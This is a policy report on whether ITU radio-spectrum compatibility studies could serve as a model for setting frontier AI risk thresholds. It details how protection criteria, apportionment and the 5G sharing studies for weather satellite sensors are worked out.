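# Could ITU-style technical studies help states agree on frontier AI risk thresholds?

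## What are ITU compatibility studies, and what are AI risk thresholds?

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency through which states coordinate their use of radio. They do this mainly through a treaty, the Radio Regulations, which divides the radio spectrum among services such as mobile telephony, broadcasting, aviation and satellites and sets the conditions under which each may operate. The ITU's 194 member states revise the treaty about every four years at a World Radiocommunication Conference (WRC), as the US telecommunications agency NTIA explains on its page *The World Radiocommunication Conference*. Between conferences, engineers from governments and companies carry out compatibility studies to determine whether a new radio use can operate without harming existing ones, and under what limits. When both uses would occupy the same band, the study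 is usually called a sharing study.

Governments and companies have also begun to discuss limits on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models. States have no treaty on such limits and no settled way to prepare one. The ITU's preparatory work is one possible template.

### Why radio needs a treaty

Radio signals cross borders, so a transmitter in one country can drown out a receiver in another, and a satellite in low orbit passes over many countries in a day. Koh (2026), who led the US delegation to the 2019 conference, argued to a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Grace Koh* that each country keeps sovereignty over its own spectrum but cannot get its full value unless other countries follow the same rules. Shared rules also lower costs, because manufacturers can build one device for all the countries that open the same band to the same use.

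The treaty is less binding than the word "treaty" suggests. The United States usually signs with reservations that protect its domestic law. *A US Agenda for World Radiocommunication Conference 27* (Kane and Scherer, 2026), a paper from a Washington think tank, notes that ITU rules do not directly bind domestic policy, although many countries copy them straight into their own. A limit in the Radio Regulations can therefore become domestic policy in countries that took little part in setting it.

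Kane and Scherer also state the principle behind the whole practice, which is that the best level of interference is not zero. A rule that allowed none would keep out almost every newcomer. A compatibility study therefore determines how much interference an existing service can tolerate and what a newcomer must do to stay below that level.

### One agenda item, from Dubai to Shanghai

The current cycle began at WRC-23 in Dubai and will end at WRC-27, which will be held in Shanghai from 18 October to 12 November 2027. Item 1.7 on the WRC-27 agenda covers new bands for mobile broadband, with future 6G networks in mind. The three candidate ranges are 4.4–4.8 GHz, 7.125–8.4 GHz and 14.8–15.35 GHz. All three are already in use. The middle range, for example, is used for fixed radio links, space research, and communications, weather and Earth-observation satellites.

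The agenda item began with Resolution 256, in which states at Dubai asked the ITU's radio sector to complete sharing and compatibility studies on the three ranges in time for 2027. States bargained over the wording of this request. An ITU draft from the conference had the middle range ending at 8,500 MHz, 100 MHz higher than in the final text. The final resolution, which appears in ITU's *Results of the first session of the Conference Preparatory Meeting for WRC-27* (2024), leaves the Americas out of the lowest range. It also leaves out a 500 MHz slice of the middle range in the region that covers Europe, Africa and the Middle East. Before the studies for WRC-27 began, delegates had thus made a political choice about what the engineers may examine. The study groups may not reopen these exclusions, because ITU rules require their work to stay strictly within the agenda item and its resolution.

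Within days, the Conference Preparatory Meeting (CPM) gave item 1.7 to Working Party 5D. The CPM is the ITU body that assigns the studies after one conference and consolidates their results before the next. It made the assignment at its first session for this cycle, CPM27-1, held in Dubai on 18 and 19 December 2023, with 345 participants and 76 member states represented. Working parties are standing groups of experts under the ITU's six study groups, which cover fields such as spectrum management and broadcasting. Eleven other working parties contribute to item 1.7, including groups on propagation, satellites and the science services.

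Under Resolution ITU-R 2-9 (ITU, 2023), one group takes responsibility for each topic, and members create a new group only where they consider it necessary. They created none in the current cycle. *ITU Preparations for CPM27-2, RA-27 and WRC-27* (Aubineau, 2024) lists eight existing working parties that share twenty agenda items. In the previous cycle, members set up Task Group 6/1, a temporary group with a single assignment, to handle the contested band between 470 and 960 MHz, which television broadcasting shares with mobile services.

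The groups must exchange data before the calculations can begin. CPM27-1 set a deadline of 31 December 2024, extendable to 1 July 2025, for contributing groups to supply the criteria, characteristics and methodologies that the studies would use. Characteristics include transmitter power and antenna pattern. The criteria are protection criteria, which set the most interference a service must tolerate, given as a level and the share of time in which interference may exceed it. A typical study then models a network of the new transmitters, calculates how much of their power would reach an existing receiver, and compares the result with the criterion.

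Any member may submit such a study, and many do. In February 2026, Working Party 5D's *Sharing and compatibility studies* (ITU, 2026) for the 7,125–8,400 MHz range had at least fourteen attachments. The fourteenth, on interference from existing services into the new mobile networks, was about 12 megabytes.

The working party has to condense this material into a draft of roughly ten pages, the target length for each item in the CPM's report. The core of the draft is a list of "methods", the ITU's term for candidate treaty solutions, usually with sample legal text. Item 1.8, on imaging radars at very high frequencies, is a simple example. According to UCC's *Brief of AI 1.8* (2026), a paper from Uganda's communications regulator, the July 2026 draft contained one method. It would give radiolocation a primary allocation at 252–275 GHz worldwide and in two higher ranges. An editor's note left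 room for more methods.

Item 1.7 has moved more slowly. In January 2026 IAFI, an Indian industry foundation, submitted *Further updates to the elements of a working document* (2026), which reproduces the draft as it then stood. Two years into the cycle, and despite large files of studies, the draft still had only placeholders for the methods, or options. According to an editor's note, the text merely compiled what members had sent in, and the working party had neither reviewed nor agreed it at any of its three meetings in 2025. Rival drafts kept arriving. The United Kingdom sent *Working document towards preliminary draft CPM text for WRC-27 agenda item 1.7* (2026) in May, and CEPT, Europe's regional group, sent *Elements of a working document towards preliminary draft CPM text* (2026) in August.

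The rules on methods are strict. Groups must keep the number of methods to a minimum. The report normally does not list "no change" to the treaty, because that is always possible, though a member state can propose including it if it gives reasons. The report cannot include sections on the views of particular states or regions, but it can include half a page of supporting reasons from a method's proponents and concerns from its critics. If members have made every effort to reconcile their approaches and still disagree, the report can present the alternatives with a justification for each, without choosing between them. A good report gives the conference a few drafted options and the reasons people disagree about them.

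The CPM's second session, CPM27-2, will finish the report in Geneva from 5 to 15 April 2027, according to ITU's *Conference Preparatory Meeting (CPM)* page. Members should receive the consolidated draft in six languages two months before the session. At the session, they can tidy and update technical results that the responsible groups have already submitted, but they cannot introduce new studies. The final version must be published at least five months before the conference. Alexander Kühn of Germany, who chairs the current cycle, told the first session that the report is for those who cannot follow every discussion in the working parties, and this may be most of its value to a small country.

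Then the conference negotiates. Its agenda instructs it to act "on the basis of proposals from administrations" (the government bodies that represent states in the ITU's radio work) and to take account of the CPM report. The negotiation therefore starts from states' proposals, with the report as an input. The studies carry more weight for some items. On item 1.1, about satellite terminals on ships and aircraft, WRC-23 instructed the next conference to act only if the studies are complete and the study groups have agreed them. Resolution 256 sets no such condition for the 6G bands and invites the conference to decide "based on results of studies".

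### Who takes part, and what consensus means

Companies, industry associations and scientific organisations can take part in the preparatory work as sector members, which are invited to the CPM along with all member states. According to Aubineau's *ITU Preparations for CPM23-2, RA-23 and WRC-23*, associates and universities may also contribute to the working parties. But states negotiate the treaty itself. In the US delegation, for example, government officials speak in the negotiating sessions, while company advisers provide technical and operational support.

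Nearly 200 administrations cannot each bargain with all the others, so much of the diplomacy runs through six regional groups:

- the Inter-American Telecommunication Commission (CITEL) for the Americas
- the European Conference of Postal and Telecommunications Administrations (CEPT)
- the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity (APT)
- the African Telecommunications Union (ATU)
- the Arab Spectrum Management Group (ASMG)
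- the Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC), for post-Soviet states

These groups form common positions while the studies are still under way. Mina, who attended an inter-regional session in Geneva for a trade publication, reports in *Weekly wrap regulators get ready for WRC 27* that study group chairs told the regions how far the work had got and where coexistence might prove difficult. A government can also commit itself before the final report exists. Neenan (2026), in *U.S. Finalizes Spectrum Positions Early for WRC*, reported on 20 November 2026 that the United States had settled its positions on a set of conference issues, more than four months before the CPM's second session. Officials said this was much faster than usual and would give them time to gather support abroad.

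Delegates decide by consensus, which means they keep working on a text until nobody insists on opposing it. At CPM27-1, for example, members could not agree on a list of vice-chairs, so the director of the ITU's radio bureau held private consultations, and the next day the meeting approved an amended list without a vote. According to Koh, delegations at the conferences usually see a call for a vote as a sign that preparation and diplomacy have failed. Koh gives several reasons why they prefer to compromise. Interference is a physical problem that will harm someone whatever the politics, and the results have treaty status. Conferences are also rare, so a failure can mean years of delay, and the many items on one agenda let delegations trade concessions.

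That account comes from a practitioner in a very large delegation. The United States sent 167 people to the 2019 conference and China sent 183. A country that sends only a handful may be silent because it agrees, or because it had nobody in the room.

### Three kinds of AI threshold

AI has no equivalent process, and the terms for risk thresholds are still loosely defined. The UK AI Security Institute and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, convened experts from AI companies, regulators and the nuclear and aviation industries at the AI Action Summit. A summary of the discussion, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describes thresholds as pre-defined points above which people consider additional mitigations necessary. It also notes that the different types have no universally accepted definitions. Three types of threshold matter most.

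A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which duties apply to a model. For example, a law might require a developer to notify a regulator before any training run of more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which safeguards or restrictions become mandatory. For example, a rule might bar a company from releasing a model that can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon until the company has effective protections against that use. Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic have published safety frameworks that contain thresholds. Developers often set capability thresholds for much the same dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that act autonomously.

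A risk threshold is a level of expected harm, defined by likelihood and severity, above which a system is unacceptable. In aviation, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. A hypothetical threshold for AI might be a one-in-a-million chance per year that a given model contributes to an event with a thousand deaths.

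The three types measure different things, and it is hard to convert one into another. Computation is the easiest to count but is a poor direct measure of harm. Expected harm is what people care about, but nobody can measure it directly. A company or a government can test for capability, but somebody must still estimate how often people would misuse it and what damage would follow. Several participants at the summit raised this conversion problem, and the summary links uncertainty about risk modelling to the variety of ways organisations now set thresholds.

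Some also doubted that figures like aviation's could be set for AI. Frontier models are new and keep changing, there are few past incidents to learn from, and a general-purpose system can do harm in too many ways to list. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also young when it began to discuss thresholds. This suggests that a new industry can start such discussions early, but it does not resolve the lack of incident data.

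Even with perfect data, setting a threshold would still require a value judgement about how safe is safe enough. The summit participants warned that a precise probability can hide this judgement. Spectrum negotiators face a milder version of the same problem. Koh told the Senate that engineering studies show what is feasible and where the risks lie, but that which trade-offs are acceptable depends on public priorities.

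### Why states might want a shared threshold

There are two reasons for states to agree on common AI thresholds rather than each set their own, and both have counterparts in radio. First, harm crosses borders. A model trained in one country can help someone in a second attack computers in a third, and pathogens, like radio signals, spread across borders. A strict national rule therefore leaves a country's own citizens exposed to laxer rules elsewhere. Second, no state wants to restrict itself alone. A government that restrains its own companies immediately loses business, and perhaps military advantage, while rivals carry on. It has more reason to accept a limit if the others accept the same one.

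States that want a common threshold could still disagree about its level. They could differ over how much risk to accept and over facts such as what a model can do, how much it improves an attacker's chances, and how well the safeguards work. If they argue about all of this at once, each can choose the facts that suit its preferred limit. The ITU's practice offers a way to settle some of the facts beforehand. Its members exchange characteristics and criteria, run studies on them, and narrow the results to a few options before the treaty conference opens.

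They do this less completely than the outline suggests. CPM27-1 discussed whether to place firmer obligations on the groups to produce commonly acceptable studies, but concluded that uniform rules might not suit every item and asked the groups only to work "as much as possible" towards common parameters and methodologies. The matter is open again, because a working draft for revising the CPM's rules, which the ITU (2026) circulated in February, includes a proposal that each responsible group agree on a methodology, input parameters and scenarios for its sharing studies. The Radiocommunication Assembly, which adopts those rules, does not meet until October 2027.

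Proposals for international AI governance sometimes cite the ITU as an institution, but none seems to describe how its study practice would apply to AI. In this report, an "AI compatibility study" is a hypothetical study, based on agreed technical inputs, that would prepare for a negotiation on AI thresholds. Could states that disagree about where to set a threshold come closer to agreeing on one by first agreeing on those inputs?

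## How is a protection criterion set?

The protection criterion of the existing service is probably the most important input that members exchange before a compatibility study. A criterion that is too strict can needlessly keep a newcomer out, and one that is too loose can disrupt a service people rely on. ITU members publish many of their criteria in Recommendations, technical texts with short codes such as RS.2017 or RA.769.

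### The interference-to-noise ratio

Every receiver generates some noise because the electrons in its circuits move at random, and this noise makes much weaker signals hard to detect. Steady, noise-like interference has much the same effect as extra receiver noise, and ITU's *Procedures for determining the potential for interference between radars* (2018) tells engineers to add the two powers together. Engineers therefore often state a criterion as I/N, the ratio of interference power to the receiver's own noise power. They express this ratio in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale on which 3 dB is a factor of about two and 10 dB a factor of ten. A negative value means the interference is weaker than the noise.

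The rise in the noise floor, in decibels, is

10·log10(1 + 10^(I/N ÷ 10))

where the 1 stands for the receiver's own noise and the second term for the interference as a fraction of it. At an I/N of −6 dB the interference is a quarter as strong as the noise, and the floor rises by about 1 dB. At −10 dB it is a tenth as strong, and the floor rises by about 0.4 dB.

These figures mean little without an estimate of what the receiver loses. Franc (2002) estimated this loss for weather radars in *Interference Protection Criteria for Meteorological Radars*, on behalf of the US National Weather Service. A radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so 25% more noise shortens the radar's range by about 5% and reduces the area it covers by roughly twice that percentage.

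| I/N | Interference as a share of noise | Rise in noise floor | Range lost | Area lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 dB | 25% | 1.0 dB | 5.4% | 11% |
| −10 dB | 10% | 0.4 dB | 2.3% | 5% |
| −12 dB | 6% | 0.3 dB | 1.4% | 3% |

Planners keep the overlap between neighbouring weather radars small to save money, so a shorter range would leave gaps in coverage or require more radars. The powers involved are tiny. One radar in the annex to Franc's paper has a noise level of about −114 dBm (114 dB below a milliwatt). At an I/N of −6 dB, it could tolerate about −120 dBm of interference, which is a millionth of a billionth of a watt.

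Different services use different values. ITU Recommendation M.1465 sets −6 dB for radiolocation radars, which detect and track objects, at 3.1–3.7 GHz. The first edition of M.1464 (ITU, 2000) set the same value for air navigation and weather radars at 2.7–2.9 GHz. A 2002 draft for weather radars near 5 GHz had −10 dB in square brackets, which the ITU uses to mark text that members have not agreed on, and some members wanted −12 dB for radars that protect lives. Astronomers who link telescopes on different continents need −20 dB, or 1% of receiver noise, according to ITU's *Protection criteria used for radio astronomical measurements* (RA.769, 2003).

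### Why a level is not enough

Interference varies because phones and satellites move, and unusual weather can carry a signal far beyond its normal reach for a few hours. A criterion therefore includes both a level of interference and the share of time that level may be exceeded. If it could never be exceeded, every transmitter's limit would depend on the rarest event. For fixed radio links, ITU (2005) called for two criteria, because a weak, constant signal and a strong one that lasts seconds do different kinds of damage.

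Leaving the share of time unstated can also cause disputes. Weather radar users used to say that interference could exceed their criterion 0% of the time. Franc reports that other services took this to mean the radar users would accept no interference at all, when they accepted any amount up to the threshold.

The criterion for sensors that look down from orbit must also specify an area. Weather satellites carry passive sensors, which transmit nothing and measure the faint microwaves that the Earth and its atmosphere give off. Measurements in the 23.6–24 GHz band are sensitive to water vapour. In 2021 comments to the US communications regulator, the US National Academy of Sciences cited research in which leaving out this band made estimates of water vapour more than 20% less precise over oceans and more than 12% less precise over land.

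Recommendation RS.2017, ITU's *Performance and interference criteria for satellite passive remote sensing* (2012), gives the criterion for this band in three parts:

- a level of −166 dBW (decibels relative to one watt) in a bandwidth of 200 MHz
- a share of 0.01% of the viewing area or measurement time in which interference may exceed that level
- a measurement area of 2,000,000 km², a square about the size of Mexico

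The area matters as much as the percentage. In a square of 2,000,000 km², 0.01% is 200 km². That is about one footprint (the patch of ground a sensor measures at once) for the sharpest sensors described in the World Meteorological Organization's *Elements related to the protection of EESS (passive)* (2018), and far less than one for the coarser sensors. EESS is the Earth exploration-satellite service, the ITU's category for satellites that carry these sensors. In its 2021 comments, the National Academy of Sciences mistakenly gave the area as 10,000,000 km², which is the figure in RS.2017 for less demanding bands. With that area, the same percentage would let interference spoil 1,000 km² instead of 200 km².

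RS.2017 is this strict because the sensors cannot distinguish natural microwaves from artificial ones. WMO distinguishes three cases. Strong interference is obviously unnatural, so forecasters discard the data and lose only those measurements. Interference below the criterion is too weak to matter. Interference between these two levels is strong enough to distort a measurement but weak enough to look like weather, so forecasting models use the distorted measurement as valid data. If this interference grows slowly as a mobile network expands, climate researchers might also mistake it for a real trend.

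### Where −166 dBW comes from

The calculation behind the level is short enough to check by hand. A passive sensor measures power as a temperature, and the smallest change it can detect is

ΔT = αT ÷ √(Bt)

where T is the total noise temperature, B the bandwidth, t the time over which the sensor averages, and α a constant for the type of receiver. A quieter receiver, a wider band or a longer look all help. For 23.6–24 GHz, RS.2017 requires sensors to detect a change of 0.05 K. The matching change in power is kΔTB, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin). In 200 MHz this comes to 1.38 × 10⁻¹⁶ watts. RS.2017 allows interference to reach 20% of that, which is 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ watts, or −165.6 dBW, and the published table rounds this to −166. In temperature terms, interference may shift the reading by a hundredth of a degree.

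Physics fixes part of this result, including Boltzmann's constant and the relation between noise, bandwidth and averaging time. It also fixes the band, because molecular resonances determine where useful signals occur. A forecaster who loses the water vapour band therefore has no substitute, whereas a mobile operator refused one band can often use another.

The 0.05 K figure has to be achievable with real receivers, but it also reflects how precise forecasters want their data to be. The same table lists a looser figure of 0.1 K for 18.6–18.8 GHz, so the permitted interference there is 3 dB higher.

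The remaining choices are judgements about tolerable loss. RS.2017 gives no reason for choosing 20% rather than 10% or 30%, or for choosing 0.01%. Changing 20% to 10% would tighten the criterion by 3 dB, as much as doubling the required sensitivity would. A reader who sees only "−166 dBW" cannot tell how much of the figure follows from physics and how much from a committee's judgement.

Radio astronomers use the same equation but arrive at a much lower interference threshold. At 23.8 GHz, RA.769 assumes a telescope with a total noise temperature of 45 K that averages over 2,000 seconds and 400 MHz. It can detect a change of 0.00005 K, a thousandth of the change that RS.2017 requires the satellites to detect. RA.769 also limits interference to 10% of the smallest detectable change. The resulting threshold is −195 dBW in 400 MHz, about 2,000 times stricter per hertz than the satellite threshold.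 The telescope's greater sensitivity accounts for a factor of about 1,000, and the stricter percentage accounts for the remaining factor of two.

Both figures apply at the receiver's input, so they don't mean that transmitters must be 2,000 times weaker near a telescope. A satellite sensor's antenna points straight at the ground and amplifies whatever it receives from there, while RA.769 assumes that interference enters the telescope from the side, without amplification.

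RA.769 contains judgements too, and it states several of them openly. The 2,000 seconds is typical of good observations across a wide band, but astronomers who study spectral lines often observe for hours. RA.769 says that ten hours would represent their work better and would make the threshold about 6 dB stricter, but its tables use 2,000 seconds. The assumption about direction is also a compromise. A transmitter exactly at the threshold will still disturb a telescope pointed within 19 degrees of it, and that region covers 5.5% of the visible sky.

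ITU's *Levels of data loss to radio astronomy observations and percentage-of-time criteria* (2015), a separate Recommendation numbered RA.1513, sets the share of time for radio astronomy. It limits data loss to 5% from all networks together and 2% from any one. The 5% is based on one country's finding that maintenance and upgrades need take no more than about 5% of its telescopes' time, or one eight-hour day a week. The drafters judged that interference should take no more than a similar amount again. The satellites' 0.01% is 500 times stricter. The difference makes some sense, because astronomers normally delete data in which they find interference and can repeat many observations, whereas a forecaster may never know that interference affected the data.

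### Who proposes the figure

The ITU divides the work by expertise. Study Group 7 covers the science services, and Study Group 5 covers services on the ground, such as mobile networks (de Matthaeis 2018). Within Study Group 7, Working Party 7C handles remote sensing and sets the criteria for weather sensors. A group that wants to put mobile networks in a neighboring band accepts that criterion rather than setting its own.

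ITU's *Compatibility analysis between a passive service and an active service* (2003) describes this arrangement. The working party responsible for each passive service develops its criteria, and other working parties use them to assess whether their own systems would interfere. The arrangement also works in the other direction. In the 5G studies for the 2019 conference, Working Party 5D, the mobile group, supplied the expected density of base stations, and the task group in charge agreed to take account of what each expert group sent. Each side describes its own equipment, so neither has to accept the other's guesses about it.

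The same pattern continues today. According to ITU (2025), 7C sent its parent study group revised criteria for radar-like sensors in orbit in March 2025. By June they had become a Recommendation, ITU's *Performance and interference criteria for active spaceborne sensors* (2025). Older criteria also remain in use. ITU still listed the 2012 text of RS.2017 as in force when it last updated its catalogue page, and UCC's *Brief of AI 1.3* (2026) lists it among the inputs to a WRC-27 agenda item on satellites. RA.769 and RA.1513 are inputs to work on radio quiet zones around observatories, according to UCC's *WRC 27 NPC preparatory brief for Agenda Item 1.16* (2026).

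Sometimes the expert group has not set a criterion for the use that needs protecting. ITU's *Studies on unwanted emission levels outside the allocated bands* (2025) examined fixed radio links next to a passive band at 114.25–116 GHz. For that band, RS.2017 has a criterion only for sensors that view the atmosphere edge-on, but satellites now also use the band to look down at the ground. The study therefore used the neighbouring band's criterion for downward-looking sensors, which is 10 dB looser than the edge-on criterion. The engineers could defend this choice because the two kinds of sensor work differently, but it meant that a study of the new fixed links had in effect set the criterion for protecting the incumbent satellite sensors.

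### Dividing the allowance

A criterion usually covers interference from all sources together. The −6 dB criterion for radars, for example, applies to the combined level when several interferers are present. If one new source used the whole allowance, any interference from others would take the total over the criterion. Studies therefore need to divide the allowance among the sources, which is called apportionment.

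Reducing power by 3 dB halves it, so two services that each stay 3 dB below the criterion will together just reach it. Four equal sources would each need to stay 6 dB below, and ten would need 10 dB. For 5G networks next to the 23.6–24 GHz band, Working Party 7C proposed an apportionment of 3 dB, which would lower the level available to 5G from −166 to −169 dBW. Several studies for the 2019 conference left this step out.

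Physics does not determine how many sources to plan for, or whether their shares should be equal. One approach is to divide the permitted degradation by legal status. A draft report on fixed links, *General methodology for derivation of protection of Fixed Service links*, allows services with equal rights to a band to degrade a link by 10%, and all others by 1%. Astronomers have a limit of 5% in total and 2% for each network, so three networks that each used their full 2% could together exceed the total. RA.1513 says that engineers have no method for adding up the losses from several systems, and leaves the apportionment to further study.

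When regulators apportion interference, they must also guess which services will arrive later. A share reserved for services that never arrive is wasted, but if regulators reserve nothing, the first newcomer takes everything available and the next must either stay out or push total interference too high.

### Do incumbents write their own protection?

An expert group that proposes its own criterion has a conflict of interest. A stricter figure places little burden on its members, but the newcomer must use weaker transmitters, better filters or less spectrum. Franc told fellow meteorologists that it was in their interest to set I/N as low as possible, but that the value should be "reasonable and defendable". Members had generally accepted −6 dB for weather radars until October 2001, when proposals for −10 dB arrived with, in Franc's words, "little written justification". The change would have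 cut the permitted interference by 60%. Franc offered the range calculations partly to support whichever value the meteorologists chose.

Users can also coordinate outside the ITU. According to *FARS meeting presentation 2009* (2009) from IEEE GRSS, a society of remote-sensing engineers, the space agencies' own frequency group counted a worldwide revision of the passive-sensor criteria among its achievements. That revision led the ITU to revise its Recommendations in 2002, so an outsider who first saw the figures at the ITU would have missed the earlier work on them.

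A published criterion can also look more like a measurement than it is. ITU's *Guidance on technical parameters and methodologies for sharing studies* (2007) lists "protection criteria" among a receiver's characteristics, alongside its sensitivity and antenna height. Engineers can measure the last two, but a protection criterion also reflects someone's view of how much loss is acceptable.

The usual reply, that only the incumbents know their receivers, is a good one for the equipment but much weaker for tolerable loss. A mobile company cannot independently know how long a telescope averages its data or how a false reading affects a forecasting model, and if it supplied those figures, they would be biased in the other direction. But knowing how a telescope works does not settle whether astronomers should lose 2% or 5% of their data so that other people can have mobile service, and the group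 that proposes the criterion has little reason to consider what others would give up.

The ITU has some checks on this bias. Other members can refuse to agree, which is why the −10 dB stayed in square brackets. The formulas are public, so a critic can redo the calculation and see which assumption most affects the result. Franc also points out that criteria in Recommendations are not binding. If a study finds two services compatible under the published figure, the matter is closed. If not, the parties can negotiate a figure better suited to their systems. The ITU's 2003 method for passive services allows for this by starting from a worst case and letting both sides refine their assumptions, including the threshold itself, on the principle that they should share the burden fairly.

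How much these checks help depends on the case. ITU lists RA.769 as incorporated by reference in the Radio Regulations, which gives it treaty force wherever the Regulations make its use mandatory. Even where a criterion is only advisory, the newcomer has to argue for departing from it, while the incumbent can point to the published number. On the other hand, astronomers could have justified a stricter criterion than the one they chose, as their 2,000-second assumption shows.

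Timing probably matters as well. RS.2017 dates from 2012, before the 5G dispute at 24 GHz, so nobody can easily claim that it was written to win that dispute. By contrast, members took up the weather radar criterion when other services began to show interest in the radar bands. A criterion written before a newcomer appears is easier to trust, although the people writing it may know less about the interference the service will face.

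Franc's table also suggests a way to limit the bias. The expert group could publish the loss at each level of interference, and a wider group that includes the newcomers could decide how much loss is acceptable. This would be less drastic than one administration's proposal to publish no radar criteria and negotiate each case separately, which would have avoided a biased number but left every study without a starting point.

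## How does a study turn a criterion into a limit, and why do studies disagree?

A protection criterion applies at the receiver, but a treaty can only regulate transmitters. For the weather satellite sensors at 23.6–24 GHz, the criterion is that interference may exceed −166 dBW in 200 MHz no more than 0.01% of the time. Before the 2019 conference, states were considering whether to open 24.25–27.5 GHz, just above the sensors' band, to 5G. Because every transmitter leaks a little power outside its own band, states had to consider an unwanted emission limit, the most power that a base station or phone may leak into another band. A compatibility study derives this limit from the criterion by calculating how much of the leaked power would reach the satellite.

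### One calculation, step by step

*Additional Sharing Study Results Using the NASA GPM Sensor*, by the US space and weather agencies NASA and NOAA, is a useful example because it shows every step. The study is undated and marked "pre-decisional". It models a sensor on GPM, a NASA satellite that measures rain and snow from an altitude of about 400 km.

The agencies began by counting transmitters. Their test area was 2,000,000 km² of the United States and Canada, the size that the criterion prescribes. Water covers 11% of it, which leaves 1,780,000 km² of land. Most of the other inputs came from Task Group 5/1, the ITU group in charge of the 5G studies. Its guidance was that 5% of the land is built up. Within the built-up area, 7% consists of urban hotspots with 30 base stations per km², and 3% of suburban hotspots with 10 per km². Averaged over the whole built-up area, that is 2.4 base stations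 per km², so the total is

1,780,000 × 0.05 × 2.4 = 213,600

5G stations do not all transmit at once. Each transmits 80% of the time and receives for the rest, and the task group assumed an average network load of 20%. That leaves 34,176 stations transmitting at any moment. The same method gives 26,717 phones transmitting.

The agencies then simulated the satellite's passes over the area. At each time step they picked 34,176 base stations at random, placed the phones around stations that were receiving, and calculated how much power from each transmitter would reach the sensor. Distance, atmospheric gases and buildings weaken the signal, while the satellite's antenna amplifies signals from the spot it is pointed at. The agencies then added up the power from all the transmitters to get the interference for that time step.

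The simulation assumed that each base station leaked −20 dBW (ten milliwatts) in 200 MHz, the maximum in the mobile industry's own specifications. The interference from base stations exceeded −140.8 dBW in 0.01% of the time steps. That level is 25.2 dB above the criterion, or about 330 times as much power. Each station would therefore have to leak 25.2 dB less than assumed, which gives a limit of −45.2 dBW. The assumed leakage does not affect the limit, because a station that leaks 10 dB less also causes 10 dB less interference.

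The agencies then made two deductions of 3 dB each. The first split the allowance equally between base stations and phones, which also leak, and lowered the limit to −48.2 dBW. The second, for apportionment, left room for interference from other radio services. The final limit for base stations is −51.2 dBW in 200 MHz, or about eight microwatts. If the industry's ten-milliwatt limit stayed in force, interference would exceed the sensor's threshold 71% of the time over this area, but the criterion allows only 0.01%.

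The equal split between base stations and phones is a choice. In the simulation, base stations cause about five times as much interference as phones. If the agencies had lowered both by the same number of decibels, the limit would have been roughly −49 dBW for each, which is 2 dB looser for base stations and 5 dB stricter for phones.

NASA and NOAA generally followed the task group's guidance, even where they doubted it. The guidance placed phones mostly straight in front of the base station, and the agencies saw no physical reason for this. It also allowed a station to use all 64 elements of its antenna for each of three simultaneous beams, which they thought impossible. They departed from the guidance by leaving out indoor phones and stations in open suburban areas, but they explained why and noted that these omissions slightly underestimated the interference.

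### The group that supplied the inputs

Task Group 5/1 existed only to prepare the 5G item for the 2019 conference. According to ITU, the cycle's first preparatory meeting, in late 2015, left all other work to existing groups but asked for a dedicated group to handle this item's "complex issues". The task group had 478 documents by the end of its sixth and last meeting, in Geneva in August 2018.

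The contributors listed on ITU's *Task Group 5/1* page include both those who judged the studies and those with a stake in the outcome. China, Russia, Brazil and France sent documents, as did the European Space Agency (ESA), the European weather satellite organisation EUMETSAT, the equipment makers Ericsson and Huawei, and the satellite company OneWeb. The mobile operators' association, GSMA, submitted its own compatibility study in 2017. Members also negotiated how to describe the results. For the final meeting, China proposed changes to the summary of the weather-band studies, and the United Kingdom proposed changes to several other summaries.

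Members agreed on most inputs, including station densities, antenna heights and propagation models, and collected these baseline assumptions in an annex to the group's report. According to WMO, which took part on the side of the weather satellites, members kept disputing three inputs: the antenna pattern, the placement of base stations, and apportionment.

### Where the leaked power goes

A 5G base station at these frequencies has an antenna made of an eight-by-eight grid of small elements. The station coordinates the signals fed to the elements to form a narrow beam, which it aims at a phone, usually downwards. Engineers disagreed about whether the leaked power follows the same beam. If the leakage stays coordinated, most of it goes towards the ground with the wanted signal. If the elements leak independently, the leakage spreads widely, as it would from a single element, and more of it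 goes up towards satellites.

The task group's baseline was the single-element pattern from Recommendation M.2101, the reference text on 5G antennas. Working Party 5D, the mobile group, produced that text, so the satellite agencies were using the newcomers' own description of their equipment. During the studies, the mobile industry argued that this description was out of date and that the leaked power might still form a beam.

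NASA and NOAA ran their simulation both ways:

| dBW in 200 MHz | Base stations, single element | Base stations, full array | Phones, single element | Phones, full array |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interference exceeded 0.01% of the time | −140.8 | −150.2 | −148.0 | −141.9 |
| Limit before deductions | −45.2 | −35.8 | −38.0 | −44.1 |
| Limit after both deductions | −51.2 | −41.8 | −44.0 | −50.1 |

For base stations, the beam loosens the limit by 9.4 dB, nearly a factor of nine. WMO's own comparison found a difference of 7 to 8 dB. A Korean study found 6.4 dB and a Chinese one 7.6 dB, according to a report by the Asia-Pacific regional group (APT, 2019).

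For phones, the effect is reversed, and the limit becomes 6.1 dB stricter. NASA and NOAA do not explain this, but a possible reason is that phones aim up at the mast, while base stations aim down at the street. The reversal may also explain why beamforming made a difference of less than 2 dB in Brazil's study, which reported base stations and phones together.

WMO made two further objections to the beamforming model. The mobile group had described a single element with a gain of 5 dBi (decibels relative to an antenna that radiates equally in all directions) and a beam 65 degrees wide. WMO said an element with that gain should have a 132-degree beam, and that the error made the array's side lobes (the weaker beams that point away from the main one) look too faint. In the model, every phone was also 1.5 metres above the ground, below the base stations, so no beam pointed upwards. When WMO's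 engineers moved 1% or 3% of the phones to heights between 6 and 22.5 metres, as if people were using them upstairs, interference rose. Together, this change and the corrected side lobes could add 5 to 10 dB of interference, enough for the beamformed antenna to interfere more than the single element.

So the parties could not be sure which antenna assumption was the cautious one. Measurements of how real antennas radiate outside their own band could have settled this. WMO reports that administrations repeatedly asked the industry for such measurements and received none. It also says it would accept a beamformed pattern if evidence and a suitable model supported it.

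### How many stations fit in one footprint

The dispute over placement began with an average density of 2.4 base stations per km². That average describes built-up land across a whole country or large region, but a high-resolution sensor covers a much smaller area at once. The most sensitive sensor type in the studies, which the ITU calls F3, has a footprint of 170 km², which would contain 406 base stations at the average density.

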